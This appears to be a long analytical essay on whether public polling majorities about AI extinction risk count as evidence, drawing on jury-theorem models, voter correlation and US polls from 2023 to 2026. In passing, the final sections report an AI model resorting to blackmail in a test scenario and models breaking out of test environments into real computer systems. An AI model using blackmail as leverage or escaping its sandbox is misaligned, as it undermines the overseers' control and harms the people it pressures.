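Some of the best evidence on how the public judges technologies comes from surveys that ask the public and scientists the same questions. Pew Research Center (2015) phoned 2,002 American adults and questioned 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, according to Live Science's *From GMOs to Climate, Public Disagrees with Scientists*. The two groups differed most over genetically modified (GM) food, which 57% of the public called generally unsafe to eat. GBH's *Scientists, General Public Have Divergent Views on Science, Report Says* (2015) gives the figures for pesticides, and Pew Research Center gives those for two ways of producing energy.

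| Opinion | Public | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| GM foods are safe to eat | 37% | 88% |
| Foods grown with pesticides are safe to eat | 28% | 68% |
| In favour of more nuclear power plants | 45% | 65% |
| In favour of more fracking | 39% | 31% |

The public was slightly less wary of fracking than the scientists were, so it does not always exaggerate danger. But its approval hardly varied with theirs. Scientists' approval ranged from 31% to 88%, while the public's stayed between 28% and 45%. The public was also slightly more favourable to fracking, which most scientists did not favour, than to GM foods, which nearly all of them thought safe. If the scientists were right, these answers look much like those of a public whose alarm has a likelihood ratio near 1.

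Four questions are a small sample, and people can oppose fracking or nuclear plants for reasons other than danger. Most of the scientists were not specialists in food or energy. Pollsters also tend to ask about technologies that are already controversial. If they asked about refrigerators, contact lenses and other everyday inventions, they would find the public rightly calm about most of them. But AI is controversial, so the relevant false-alarm rate is the one for controversial technologies, which may be high.

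Later surveys suggest that many of these opinions are weakly held. When Pew Research Center let people say they were not sure about the safety of GM food, 26% did, and 58% of those then leaned towards a neutral answer. In 2018, Pew found that 49% of Americans thought GM foods were worse for health than other foods, 10 points more than in an earlier survey. No discovery about the food explains this shift. In the worked example, the public's answers about a dangerous technology and a safe one differed by only 10 points, so this kind of drift could easily hide any evidence those answers contain.

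People outside the United States share this suspicion. Pew Research Center's *Science and Scientists Held in High Esteem Across Global Publics* (2020) reports that a median of roughly half of adults across 20 publics, surveyed from October 2019 to March 2020, considered GM foods unsafe. Their agreement would be impressive if each country had judged the matter independently, but people in many countries may simply share a distaste for altered food.

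### Alarms that proved false and alarms that proved right

GM food is probably the clearest false alarm that a majority has shared. Americans have eaten it since the mid-1990s, and researchers have found no harm to health from the foods on sale. The technique behind it, splicing genes between organisms, caused an earlier alarm in the mid-1970s. After molecular biologists called for caution, critics warned that engineered bacteria might escape and start epidemics. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the experiments at Harvard and MIT. The epidemics never came, and people with diabetes have injected insulin made by engineered bacteria since 1982.

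Other alarms were well founded. In October 1924, five workers died after making the lead additive for petrol at a refinery in New Jersey. Newspapers took up the story, and several cities and states banned leaded petrol. A federal committee decided in 1926 that it saw no good reason to prohibit the fuel, and Americans burned it for half a century, until research showed how badly lead was harming children. In 1974, two chemists warned that the gases in aerosol cans could destroy the ozone layer. Many Americans stopped buying the cans before the government banned most of them in 1978, and in 1985 British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

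Stories like these show that public alarm can be right, even against official advice, and that it can be wrong for decades. But we can't calculate the likelihood ratio from them. We would need a list of all new technologies, dangerous and safe, with the share of people who were alarmed by each. The list would have to include dangers that hardly anyone worried about, such as the machines shoe shops used to X-ray children's feet from the 1920s to the 1950s. It would also have to include thousands of harmless inventions that nobody feared, which historians seldom write about. Pollsters did not ask about most of these cases at the time, so we don't know whether most people were alarmed.

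We can't use past predictions of extinction to measure how well the public recognises the danger, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. In 2008, a few people sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would produce a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They were wrong, like everyone before them who had predicted that humanity was about to end. But anyone alive to check would find that every past prediction was wrong, whether people were good or bad at recognising the danger, so the record is not evidence that the public is incompetent at this.

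Survival is also weak evidence about whether a claim of risk was correct. A person who said in 1962 that the chance of nuclear war was at least one in ten was not refuted when no war happened, since an event with a one-in-ten chance fails to happen nine times out of ten. A reader who wants to check how well people judge the one-in-ten claim about AI has to look at how well they judged lesser hazards and hope that the skill carries over.

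### Whether errors cancel out

Even if most people know very little about AI, a large group might still get the answer right because its members' mistakes cancel out. The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro made this case for American public opinion in *The Rational Public* (1992). They argued that individual survey answers may be poorly informed and change from month to month, but that much of this is random noise. In their view, averaging over thousands of people removes that noise and leaves a stable and sensible collective opinion.

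Suppose 200 out of 1,000 people know the right answer to a question and the other 800 guess by tossing a coin. About 400 of the guessers will be right, which makes about 600 right answers in all. The guessers would have to be extraordinarily unlucky to outvote the 200 who know.

The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that people's mistakes about public affairs are systematic, not random. He compared the answers of 1,510 ordinary Americans and 250 economists in a 1996 survey about the economy. If errors were random, the two groups' average answers should have been about the same. They were far apart on many questions, and the gaps remained after Caplan adjusted for income, job security and political views. One bias he identified was pessimism, a tendency to think the economy was doing worse than it was. In the example of the 1,000 people, the majority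 will be wrong if more than 62.5% of the guessers choose the wrong answer.

There is some evidence that people's errors about danger lean the same way. The Swedish physician Hans Rosling quizzed people about the state of the world. According to the summary of his findings in *Unobtrusive measures of prejudice*, most people think the world is poorer, less healthy and more dangerous than it is, and their errors are skewed towards danger rather than random. Pachur's results count against a simple version of this idea, that people exaggerate whatever is dramatic, but those results concern familiar causes of death rather than new threats.

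Caplan's objection refutes the claim that the majority is probably right, but it does not show that majority belief is worthless as evidence. Suppose that 200 people in a poll of 1,000 can tell whether AI is dangerous, and that the other 800 go by their general mood, so that 65% of them say yes whatever the truth. About 72% of the whole group will then say yes if AI is dangerous, and about 52% if it is safe. A reader who knew about this lean could use the size of the majority to distinguish the two cases, and would take the 53% in the Yahoo/YouGov poll as a sign of safety. If the 800 were evenly split, the figures would be 60% and 40%, and the same 53% would be a sign of danger. The reader would therefore need to know the lean to within a few points, and nobody has measured it. It is also generous to assume that a fifth of the public can tell whether AI is dangerous, when even AI specialists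 disagree.

### Unequal competence

Unequal competence need not stop a very large group from being right, even in the extreme case where only a few members know the answer, as long as average competence is above one half. Dietrich adds that this must be true both when the correct answer is yes and when it is no. If a tenth of the public is right 90% of the time and everyone else does slightly worse than chance, at 48%, the average is 52.2%. With 1,001 such people voting independently, the majority is right about 92% of the time, and with a million it is practically certain to be right.

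If the other nine-tenths are right 45% of the time instead of 48%, however, the average falls to 49.5%, and a majority of a million people is practically certain to be wrong. The well-informed tenth is as accurate as before, but the slightly larger bias among the rest cancels its contribution. When most people know little about a subject, the result depends far more on which way they lean than on how accurate the specialists are.

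Adding voters can make a majority less reliable, but this is less of a danger for polls than for committees that start with their best members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the danger is smaller if the larger group is a fresh draw from the same population. Pollsters try to sample this way, so a majority of 2,000 respondents should be, on average, no less reliable than a majority of 200.

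Differences in knowledge among respondents can also help a reader who knows how each person answered. In 2018, Americans who knew less about science were more likely to mistrust GM food and food additives, according to Pacific Standard's *The Less People Understand Science, the More Afraid of GMOs They Are*. If alarm falls as knowledge rises, ignorance probably explains much of the majority's alarm. If alarm about AI rose with knowledge, that pattern would be better evidence of danger than the overall percentage of people who are alarmed. But knowledge tends to correlate with education, income and politics, so either pattern would need careful interpretation.

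### Beliefs that cost nothing

Caplan also offered an explanation of why errors might persist, which he calls rational irrationality. A shopper who is wrong about which fruit is ripe eats bad fruit and learns from it, but a voter who is wrong about trade policy suffers almost nothing, because her one vote will not decide the election. She therefore has little reason to study the subject and can believe whatever she finds comfortable or flattering.

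The argument applies especially strongly to AI. Hardly anyone's opinion about AI extinction will affect whether it happens, and if it does happen, those who worried will die along with those who didn't. Answering a pollster has even less effect than voting, because it elects nobody. The Argument found that a quarter of voters thought AI could end humanity but did not rank it as an important issue, which is what one would expect if holding many of these beliefs has no consequences for the people who hold them.

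However, people can act on a belief even when holding it demands little of them. Pew Research Center found that 35% of people who thought GM foods unsafe always checked for them when shopping, compared with 9% of those who thought them safe. Most of the worried did not always check, but their worry still affected how they shopped. Most people have no comparable way to act on a belief about extinction from AI, so it is hard for them or anyone else to find out how seriously they hold it.

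The argument also doesn't establish whether people's errors should lean towards alarm or dismissal. People may enjoy denouncing rich technology companies, which would push them towards alarm. But believing that one's children may be killed is unpleasant, and people who enjoy using AI or own shares in the companies that make it have reasons to dismiss the danger. If people pay little attention to the facts, their answers will depend less on whether AI is dangerous, and the likelihood ratio will be closer to 1, which is a reason to ignore the majority but not to believe the opposite.

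### Whether the core worry needs expertise

The best defence of public competence is that the central question about AI is not technical. Companies are trying to build something more capable than people. More capable beings tend to get their way with less capable ones, as people do with farm animals, so people might lose control of what happens to them. Nobody needs to understand neural networks to follow this, just as nobody needs to understand metallurgy to see the danger in handing a stranger a gun. On this view the public may even have an advantage, since an engineer absorbed in the details, whose salary depends on the work, can miss what is plain to everybody else.

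People have a lifetime's experience of bosses, rivals, governments and bullies, so they are probably good judges of what happens when one side is much stronger than the other. But the argument from AI capability to human extinction also requires that AI become much more capable than people, that it act on aims that conflict with human survival, and that the people in charge fail to prevent this. How likely each of these is depends on how developers train AI systems, how well they can check the results, and what governments and companies do. People learn little about these things from ordinary experience. They can easily see that losing control of AI is possible and still have no idea whether the chance is 1% or 50%.

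The polls also give reason to doubt that this argument explains most people's worry about AI. Most of Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about humans using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 53% thought it likely that AI will destroy humanity, and 61% thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence. At least 14% must therefore have given both answers, which is more than a quarter of those who thought AI likely to destroy humanity. Even if they used "likely" loosely, their fear does not seem to rest on the idea of a more intelligent successor.

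Suppose, though, that every worried respondent had reasoned this way. The argument is simple enough to occur to people whether or not AI is dangerous. It would be just as persuasive if developers had found a reliable way to control AI but the public had not heard about it or did not understand it. People would say yes in either case, so the number who did would be poor evidence of whether AI is dangerous. If the argument is good, it gives a reader reason to worry once she understands it, and learning that millions of others find it convincing adds little.

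## Independence, shared evidence and common causes

Condorcet's remaining premise is that voters err independently, and a shared influence can violate it. If millions of people worry about AI because the same simple argument has occurred to each of them, they will tend to be right or wrong together, even if they have never met.

### What independence requires

Two voters are independent if the chance that one is right stays the same whether or not the other is right. If two independent voters are each right half the time, they are both right 25% of the time. If one always copies the other, that figure rises to 50%. The proof of the jury theorem multiplies the voters' separate probabilities. Estlund (1994) points out in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that this step is valid only for independent voters.

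Competent voters often agree because they are responding to the same truth. Such agreement doesn't undermine the theorem, which in its usual version requires only that voters be independent given the truth. Dietrich offers a way to test for this. If you learned the correct answer to a question, and then that 99 of the first 100 voters got it wrong, you would suspect that something had misled them all, and you would expect the next voter to be wrong too. If the voters were independent in this sense, you could infer nothing about the next voter from those 99 errors.

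A secret ballot stops people from copying one another's votes, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it does not make those votes independent. Voters who never communicate may still have read the same reports, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room. Dietrich and List (2004) illustrate the point with an illness in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. A sore throat does not cause a fever, but flu causes both, so someone with a sore throat is more likely to have a fever.

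Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks many economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to one another. Most of the economists will still be wrong if the published figures make the banks look healthier than they are, or if they all rely on the same mistaken theory of how markets move. A pollster who interviews people separately about AI risk has the same problem, because her respondents may have watched the same films, heard the same warnings and picked up the same idea of what a machine cleverer than people would want.

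In 1956, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated the general principle that if two things are correlated and neither affects the other, they have a common cause, and they become independent once we hold all their common causes fixed. Most work on dependent voters amounts to choosing which common causes to model.

### Copying an opinion leader

The simplest way to model dependence between voters is to include a single opinion leader, who may be a person or any other outside influence. Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989) introduced such a model in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*. As *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) describes it, each voter copies the leader with some fixed probability and otherwise uses her own judgement, and the leader is no more competent than anyone else.

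Suppose that everyone, including the leader, judges correctly 60% of the time, and that each voter copies the leader 10% of the time and otherwise judges independently. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only if she ignores him and judges correctly, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. Because this is above one half, the majority of a very large group will be right even when the leader is wrong. If voters copy him 20% of the time, the probability falls to 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, and the majority of a very large group will share his mistakes. The group is then right only about 60% of the time, as often as the leader alone.

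Karge and colleagues show that the majority in a large group can be relied on when the leader is wrong only if voters copy the leader at a rate below d/(1 + d), where d is the probability that a voter's own judgement is right minus the probability that it is wrong. At 60% competence, d is 0.2 and the threshold is one in six. At 51% competence, the threshold is just under one in fifty, so people who are barely better than chance could lose the whole benefit of their numbers by copying one source 2% of the time. Karge and colleagues also show that the same threshold holds when voters differ in competence and some are worse than chance, as long as d is the average across voters. Several leaders usually do less damage than one, but if they always agree, the effect is the same as having a single leader.

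Even above the threshold, the exact vote share can be more informative than which side has the majority. In the example with 20% copying, 68% of a large group is right when the leader is right and 48% when he is wrong. If AI is dangerous, the share who say so will be about 68% or 48%, and if it is safe, about 32% or 52%. A reader who knew these figures could infer from a 52% majority for danger that AI was safe. The exact share remains informative because every respondent still relies partly on her own judgement. But to use it, the reader would have to know the rate of copying and the public's competence to within a few points.

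### Correlation and the effective number of voters

We can also describe dependence by the correlation between voters, whether it comes from a leader or another cause. For two voters of equal competence, the correlation r is the chance that the second is right when the first is right, minus the chance that the second is right when the first is wrong. If each is right 60% of the time and r is 0.1, those chances are 64% and 54%. The correlation is 0 for independent voters and 1 for voters who are always right or wrong together.

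In 1992 Krishna Ladha proved a jury theorem for voters with correlations of this kind. According to Karge and colleagues, he let each pair of voters have its own correlation and limited the average. Dietrich and List report that earlier models like his kept Condorcet's conclusion that a very large majority is almost certain to be right, as long as the correlations are not too high. But in a large group, even a correlation that looks small can be too high.

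To see why, consider how much the share of right answers varies from one occasion to another. Statisticians measure this by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. With n independent voters, the variance of the share is 1/n of the variance of a single answer. Correlation adds a contribution from every pair of voters, which makes it (1 + (n − 1)r)/n instead. The share therefore varies as much as it would with this many independent voters:

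effective number of voters = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

The 1,770 respondents in the Yahoo/YouGov poll would count as about 10 independent respondents if the correlation between them, r, were 0.1. As the sample grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

| Correlation between two voters | 100 respondents count as | 1,770 respondents count as | 250 million people count as |
|---|---|---|---|
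| 0 | 100 | 1,770 | 250 million |
| 0.001 | 91 | 639 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Nobody has measured r for opinions about AI, and a single poll can't measure it, because a correlation between people's errors shows up only over many questions. The formula still gives a rough idea of how much dependence matters. If the respondents count as only 10 independent voters, the 53–47 split becomes a margin of about 0.6 of a vote, and at 55% competence List's formula gives a likelihood ratio of 1.1 instead of 1.7 billion.

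This is only a rough guide, because the effective number measures variance and isn't an exact jury probability. Ten independent voters who are each right 60% of the time would reach the right verdict about three times in four, but a huge group with the same competence and a correlation of 0.1 may do much better or much worse. If shared influences help people half the time, making each right 75.5% of the time, and mislead them the other half, making each right 44.5% of the time, average competence is 60% and the correlation is 0.1. A huge majority is then right only half the time. If people are instead right 87% of the time on a quarter of occasions and 51% of the time on the rest, average competence is still 60% and the correlation is still about 0.1. But a huge majority is now practically always right, because people are better than chance on every occasion. The reliability of a large group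 therefore depends on how often shared influences lead most of its members to the wrong answer.

### Shared evidence

Dietrich and List built a model to address that question for juries whose members all hear the same evidence in a courtroom. They argue that members of most real juries, and of many committees and expert panels, also share the same evidence.

In their model, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence. Any body of evidence has an ideal interpretation, the one that the best possible observer would give, and each juror has a better than even chance of matching it. As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal interpretation. But even that interpretation may be wrong, as when an innocent defendant looks like the murderer on camera, so the majority's chance of being right approaches only the chance that the evidence is not misleading. A court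 that convicts only when guilt is more than 95% probable may therefore be unable to convict anyone, even on the unanimous vote of ten million jurors.

Suppose that alarming news coverage of AI is 80% likely if AI is dangerous and 50% likely if it is not, because frightening stories attract readers either way. Suppose also that everyone believes the coverage. A poll will then find universal alarm whenever the coverage is alarming, so the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 50, or 1.6. Someone who gave the danger a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to odds of 1.6 to 9 after seeing such a poll, a probability of about 15%. She should reach the same figure whether the pollster interviewed one person, 1,770 people or the whole country. Reaching even odds would require a ratio of 9, which no poll of these people could provide.

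Real people follow the news less faithfully. Suppose each person independently agrees with the coverage 70% of the time. Each person then has a 62% chance of being alarmed if AI is dangerous (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) and a 50% chance if it is not, so the ratio for one alarmed person is 1.24. Larger groups of alarmed people are stronger evidence, but only up to a limit. The last column below shows what would happen if every respondent followed a different outlet and each outlet judged AI independently with the same reliability.

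| Respondents, all alarmed | Likelihood ratio if they share one source | Likelihood ratio if each has a separate source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.51 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 1.60 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 2.2 billion |

When poll respondents all rely on the same news coverage, adding more of them only makes a reader surer of what the coverage reported. A reader who has already seen the coverage learns nothing new from the poll, so its likelihood ratio is 1 for her. If she raises her probability once for the coverage and again for the poll, she counts the same evidence twice.

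The poll could still help her if she has seen the evidence but doesn't know what to make of it. Under Dietrich and List's assumptions, a large majority is an excellent guide to the ideal interpretation, so a juror confused by forensic testimony would do well to ask the other eleven. This depends on most people being better than chance at interpreting that particular evidence. They probably are when the evidence is testimony about where someone was on a certain night, but this is much less clear for arguments about how a future AI system would behave.

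A majority belief that rests on a shared source can still be strong evidence, depending on how closely the source follows the facts. Nearly everyone who believes that an earthquake struck a distant country learned of it from a few news agencies, and their belief is excellent evidence because the agencies hardly ever report earthquakes that didn't happen. If alarming coverage of AI were 90% likely when AI was dangerous and 1% likely when it was safe, the likelihood ratio would be 90.

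### The dilemma about competence and independence

Holding the coverage fixed makes the respondents in the last example independent, but we still can't rely on Condorcet's theorem. Given that the news was alarming, the respondents are independent because only private differences remain between them. But each now says "dangerous" 70% of the time whatever the truth, so each is 70% competent if AI is dangerous and 30% competent if it is safe. We can't tell whether they are better than chance unless we already know which is true. If we leave the coverage open, each respondent is right 62% of the time when AI is dangerous, but the respondents are no longer independent.

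Dietrich shows that this dilemma is general. To make independence plausible, we have to fix every common cause of the votes, including all the shared evidence. The voters may then be competent, but we can't know that they are. To make competence plausible, we have to consider a wide class of problems, most of which are not misleading. The common causes then vary from one problem to the next and correlate the votes, so we can be fairly sure that independence is false.

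Dietrich complains that writers can therefore make both premises look justified at once by switching between a class of questions and a particular one. The same distinction explains an old disagreement about discussion before a vote. As Estlund recounts it, John Rawls held that voters who influence one another through discussion are not independent, while Jeremy Waldron held that discussion doesn't undermine independence unless one person chooses an option just because another did. On Dietrich's analysis, Waldron is right if we hold the discussion fixed, and Rawls is right if we don't.

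The votes also add little information once the common causes are held fixed. Dietrich notes that if people shared all their evidence and reasoned perfectly from it, each person's vote would be certain in advance. If they reasoned imperfectly, the remaining differences between their votes would come from factors such as how well each person had slept.

### A theorem with a limit below certainty

Dietrich and Spiekermann avoid the dilemma by holding the common causes fixed and assuming less competence. They call a problem, including its particular evidence and circumstances, easy if voters get it right more than half the time and difficult if they get it right less than half the time. Voters may be incompetent on some problems, but problems that they get right 60% of the time must be at least as common as problems that they get right 40% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair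 of rates equally far above and below 50%.

Under these premises, a larger group is at least as reliable as a smaller one. As the group grows, its chance of being right approaches the share of problems that are easy, plus half the share on which people do exactly as well as chance. If 80% of problems are easy and 20% are difficult, the majority in a very large group will be right about 80% of the time.

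In one illustration, voters are certain to be right on 10% of problems, 80% likely to be right on another 20%, and 60% likely to be right on another 35%. On the remaining 35%, they do worse than chance. A single voter is right 57% of the time on average, and a huge group is right only 65% of the time.

The condition about matching degrees is needed because good average competence isn't enough. Suppose half of all problems are easy and half are difficult, and each economist gets 99% of the easy ones and 49% of the difficult ones right. One economist is then right 74% of the time. A huge panel gets almost every easy problem right and almost every difficult one wrong, so it is right only about 50% of the time, and the government would do better to ask a single economist.

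This theorem is a much better guide for a reader of polls than Condorcet's. If a huge majority is right 80% of the time, whether or not the danger is real, its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises a probability of 1% to just under 4%. At 65%, the ratio is less than 2. To estimate the share of easy problems, the reader still has to choose a class of questions to compare with the one about AI, as she did with the Oregon study of causes of death.

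Under the theorem's new premises, discussion and education can also make the public more reliable by turning difficult problems into easy ones, but adding people can't raise the limit on its reliability. Condorcet's premises instead imply that a large enough group is almost infallible already, and that discussion can only threaten its independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says discussion can be expected to improve people's judgement in most cases, though it warns that people sometimes share misleading evidence or follow a bad leader.

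### Deference that adds judgement

Estlund argues that two voters can listen to the same leader and still be independent in the sense the theorem requires, which is that one voter's being right is no guide to whether the other is right. In his example, the leader is right 80% of the time, and the two voters are each right 60% of the time and agree with the leader 60% of the time. Estlund chooses the probabilities of the combinations so that both voters are right 36% of the time, which is 60% of 60%, as independence requires. Listening to the leader also helps them, since voters in his comparison case, who don't defer, are right only 55% of the time.

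However, voters must be discerning about when to defer. Estlund imagines a voter who follows the editorials in the *New York Times* seven times out of ten but is no better than random at choosing when to reject them. If the editorials are right 70% of the time, she is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and her votes are not independent of those of other people who do the same. By Estlund's rule, she would have to be right at least as often as she agreed with the editorials, here 70% of the time. She could do this only if she knew something about where the newspaper tends to be wrong.

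Estlund sees that his first example depends on a strange coincidence, in which the voters' dependence when the leader is right offsets their dependence when he is wrong. He gives a second set of numbers meant to avoid this, but it doesn't quite succeed. Each voter is now right 62.5% of the time when the leader is right and 50% of the time when he is wrong. If the leader were the two voters' only connection, both would be right 36.25% of the time. Estlund gets 36% only because, when the leader is wrong, his voters are both right slightly less often than they would be without another connection.

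Even a quarter of a percentage point corresponds to a correlation of about 0.01, which limits the effective number of voters to 96, however many there are. A huge group of such voters would be right about 90% of the time. Estlund calculates that 10,000 voters in 20 factions, each with its own leader, could count as at least 9,980 independent voters. If voters in the same faction have a correlation of 0.01 and the factions are independent of one another, the effective number is about 1,600. That is much smaller than Estlund's figure but still 80 times the number of leaders, so he is still right that people who follow a leader with some discernment can add a great deal to what the leader knows.

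### Whether followers add evidence

Philosophers have had a similar debate about testimony. Goldman (2001) argued in *Experts* that when experts disagree, a layperson shouldn't simply side with the majority. His clearest case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. A follower would accept the guru's claim just as readily if it were false as if it were true. Once we know what the guru thinks, her agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so does the agreement of ten thousand others like her.

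In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea, but he argues that people who aren't independent can sometimes add evidence. A follower has usually chosen her guru. If she is at all good at telling reliable people from unreliable ones, her choice is some evidence that he is reliable, even if she knows nothing about the subject and accepts everything he says about it. Jennifer Lackey later defended the importance of numbers on the related ground that someone who relies on a source can still watch it for signs of error and stop believing it if she finds them.

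Suppose that a follower accepts 90% of the guru's true claims and 60% of his false ones. Her agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If ten followers check a claim independently and all accept it, the combined ratio is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. But if all ten apply the same test, such as whether he sounds sure of himself, they will all reach the same result, and their agreement is no stronger evidence than one follower's. The same is true of rumours, which Coady also discusses. A story that has passed through ten people who repeat everything they hear is no more credible than when the first of them told it. But if each of them drops stories that she has her own reasons to think false, the story's survival is evidence that it is true.

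For all these cases, Barnett proposes asking whether, before we learned what the people thought, we should have expected them to agree. If we could have predicted with certainty that twenty people would reach the same conclusion, their shared belief is only as much evidence as one person's belief. We could have predicted agreement among the guru's unquestioning followers, but not among the discerning ones. By the same test, agreement about AI between people who trust different sources and usually disagree would be stronger evidence than agreement among the readers of one newspaper.

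Most people who believe that AI is dangerous must be followers to some extent, since few of them have studied the systems. How much their belief adds to the evidence depends on how well they can judge their sources. Patients can often see whether a doctor's treatments work, and investors can see whether an adviser's tips make money, but nobody can check a scientist's record of predicting human extinction. People can still reject a source that has lied to them or has something to sell, and if many of them do this separately, their agreement is some evidence that the warnings are sincere. But a sincere scientist may be mistaken about AI, and followers would have no easy way to find out.

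## How far beliefs about AI danger come from shared sources

People who rely on the same sources tend to change their minds at the same time. If respondents judged AI independently, some would become more worried in a given year and others less, and the share who are worried would stay about the same. Polls that repeat a question over several years therefore give some idea of how far people's answers depend on one another.

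### One question from 2023 to 2026

Since April 2023, YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The first poll, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), had by far the largest sample. YouGov repeated the question a few days later, with different questions around it, and again that November. Two figures for 2025 come from YouGov (2025), and the latest national figure comes from YouGov (2026). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey from late 2024 about the same possibility.

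| Interviews | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The first two polls came within weeks of an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders asked for a six-month pause in some AI research. In May that year, senior figures in the field signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and in early November Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. Yet on 20 November concern was slightly lower than in April. It fell much further over the next year, although AI companies kept releasing better models and prominent scientists kept repeating their warnings. The late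 2024 survey followed a presidential election that had filled the news for months, so people may have been thinking less about AI.

Concern recovered in the spring of 2025. That May, Anthropic reported that one of its models had resorted to blackmail in a fictional test scenario, and the story got wide coverage. But people were turning against AI more generally. YouGov found that the share who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Some of the extra worry about extinction may have been part of this wider dislike.

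Samples of about 1,100 people have a margin of error of about 4 points, so the fall of 9 or 10 points by the winter of 2024–25 is almost certainly real, and the rise of 6 points the next spring probably is too. But between April 2023 and April 2026, while AI systems improved greatly, the share of Americans who worried that AI would end the human race hardly changed, going from 46% to 45%. The share who were not sure rose from 13% to 18%.

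### Liberals and conservatives

The national figures obscure a large rise in concern among liberals. In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, compared with 44% of conservatives. Even if each poll included only 300 liberals, sampling error would seldom produce a change of more than about 8 points, so the 19-point rise needs another explanation.

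Political cues are an obvious candidate for a shared source. A cue is a signal from a leader or party about which opinion goes with being on their side, and people often adopt such opinions without studying the subject. President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk, according to The Express Tribune, while Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Message testing also suggests that political cues matter. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) followed an earlier test in which the researchers told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, even though Musk had campaigned for Trump in 2024.

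The partisan split seems fairly recent. In data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI. A few months later, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from late September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The questions differ too much for these results to establish a trend. Also in September, Public First's question about destroying humanity showed a gap of only 10 points between Harris and Trump voters.

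Liberals and conservatives could have learned the same facts about AI. If everyone had responded only to those facts, we would expect both groups to have changed their views. But the split doesn't show which group judged better. Liberals may have noticed real evidence that conservatives ignored because their leaders dismissed it. Or liberals may have turned against an industry they associate with Trump, while conservatives saw no reason to change their minds. Or the news may have worried conservatives while Trump reassured them, and the two effects cancelled out. In each case, people's answers depend partly on what others in their political camp think, which makes those answers less independent.

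Clearer Thinking also found that its statistical model, which included demographic factors, explained only 8% of the differences in how concerned people were. A model of this kind can't detect the effect of a news story that worries everybody equally, because such a story creates no differences between groups. The low figure therefore doesn't show that people reach their opinions separately.

### September 2026

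Several of the polls with the largest majorities came just after an unusually concentrated burst of warnings. On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). By the next day his post had more than 110 million views, according to *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026).

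Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026). Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, also posted in support. A week after the resignation, *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were surging.

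Public First began interviewing on 13 September, five days after Coxon's post. CBS News published its poll on the 18th and Quinnipiac on the 30th. Many respondents had probably seen the posts or heard about them. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother, Molly Kinder, who came across the insiders' warnings on her phone while walking home from her children's school and stopped in the street. If thousands of respondents had the same experience that week, their alarm came largely from the same few posts.

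Timing alone does not prove that the posts caused the answers. To measure their effect, we would need the same question asked just before and just after 8 September, but the questions behind the September majorities have no such baseline. The Argument's poll in early summer can't serve as a baseline because its wording was stronger. Liberals' concern could have risen at any time after 2023. People also had other reasons to worry by September, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced during the summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

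Pollsters also chose when to ask. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* introduces its results as a response to that week's warnings. The day after Coxon resigned, Lost Coast Outpost, a local news site in California, ran *POLL! Are You Worried That A.I. Might Kill Us All?* (2026) and opened it with a summary of his post, so readers saw the warning just before they voted. A reader poll like this has no scientific value, but professional pollsters also tend to ask about AI when it is in the news. Published polls may therefore show people at their most worried, and nobody would have published comparable results from a quiet week.

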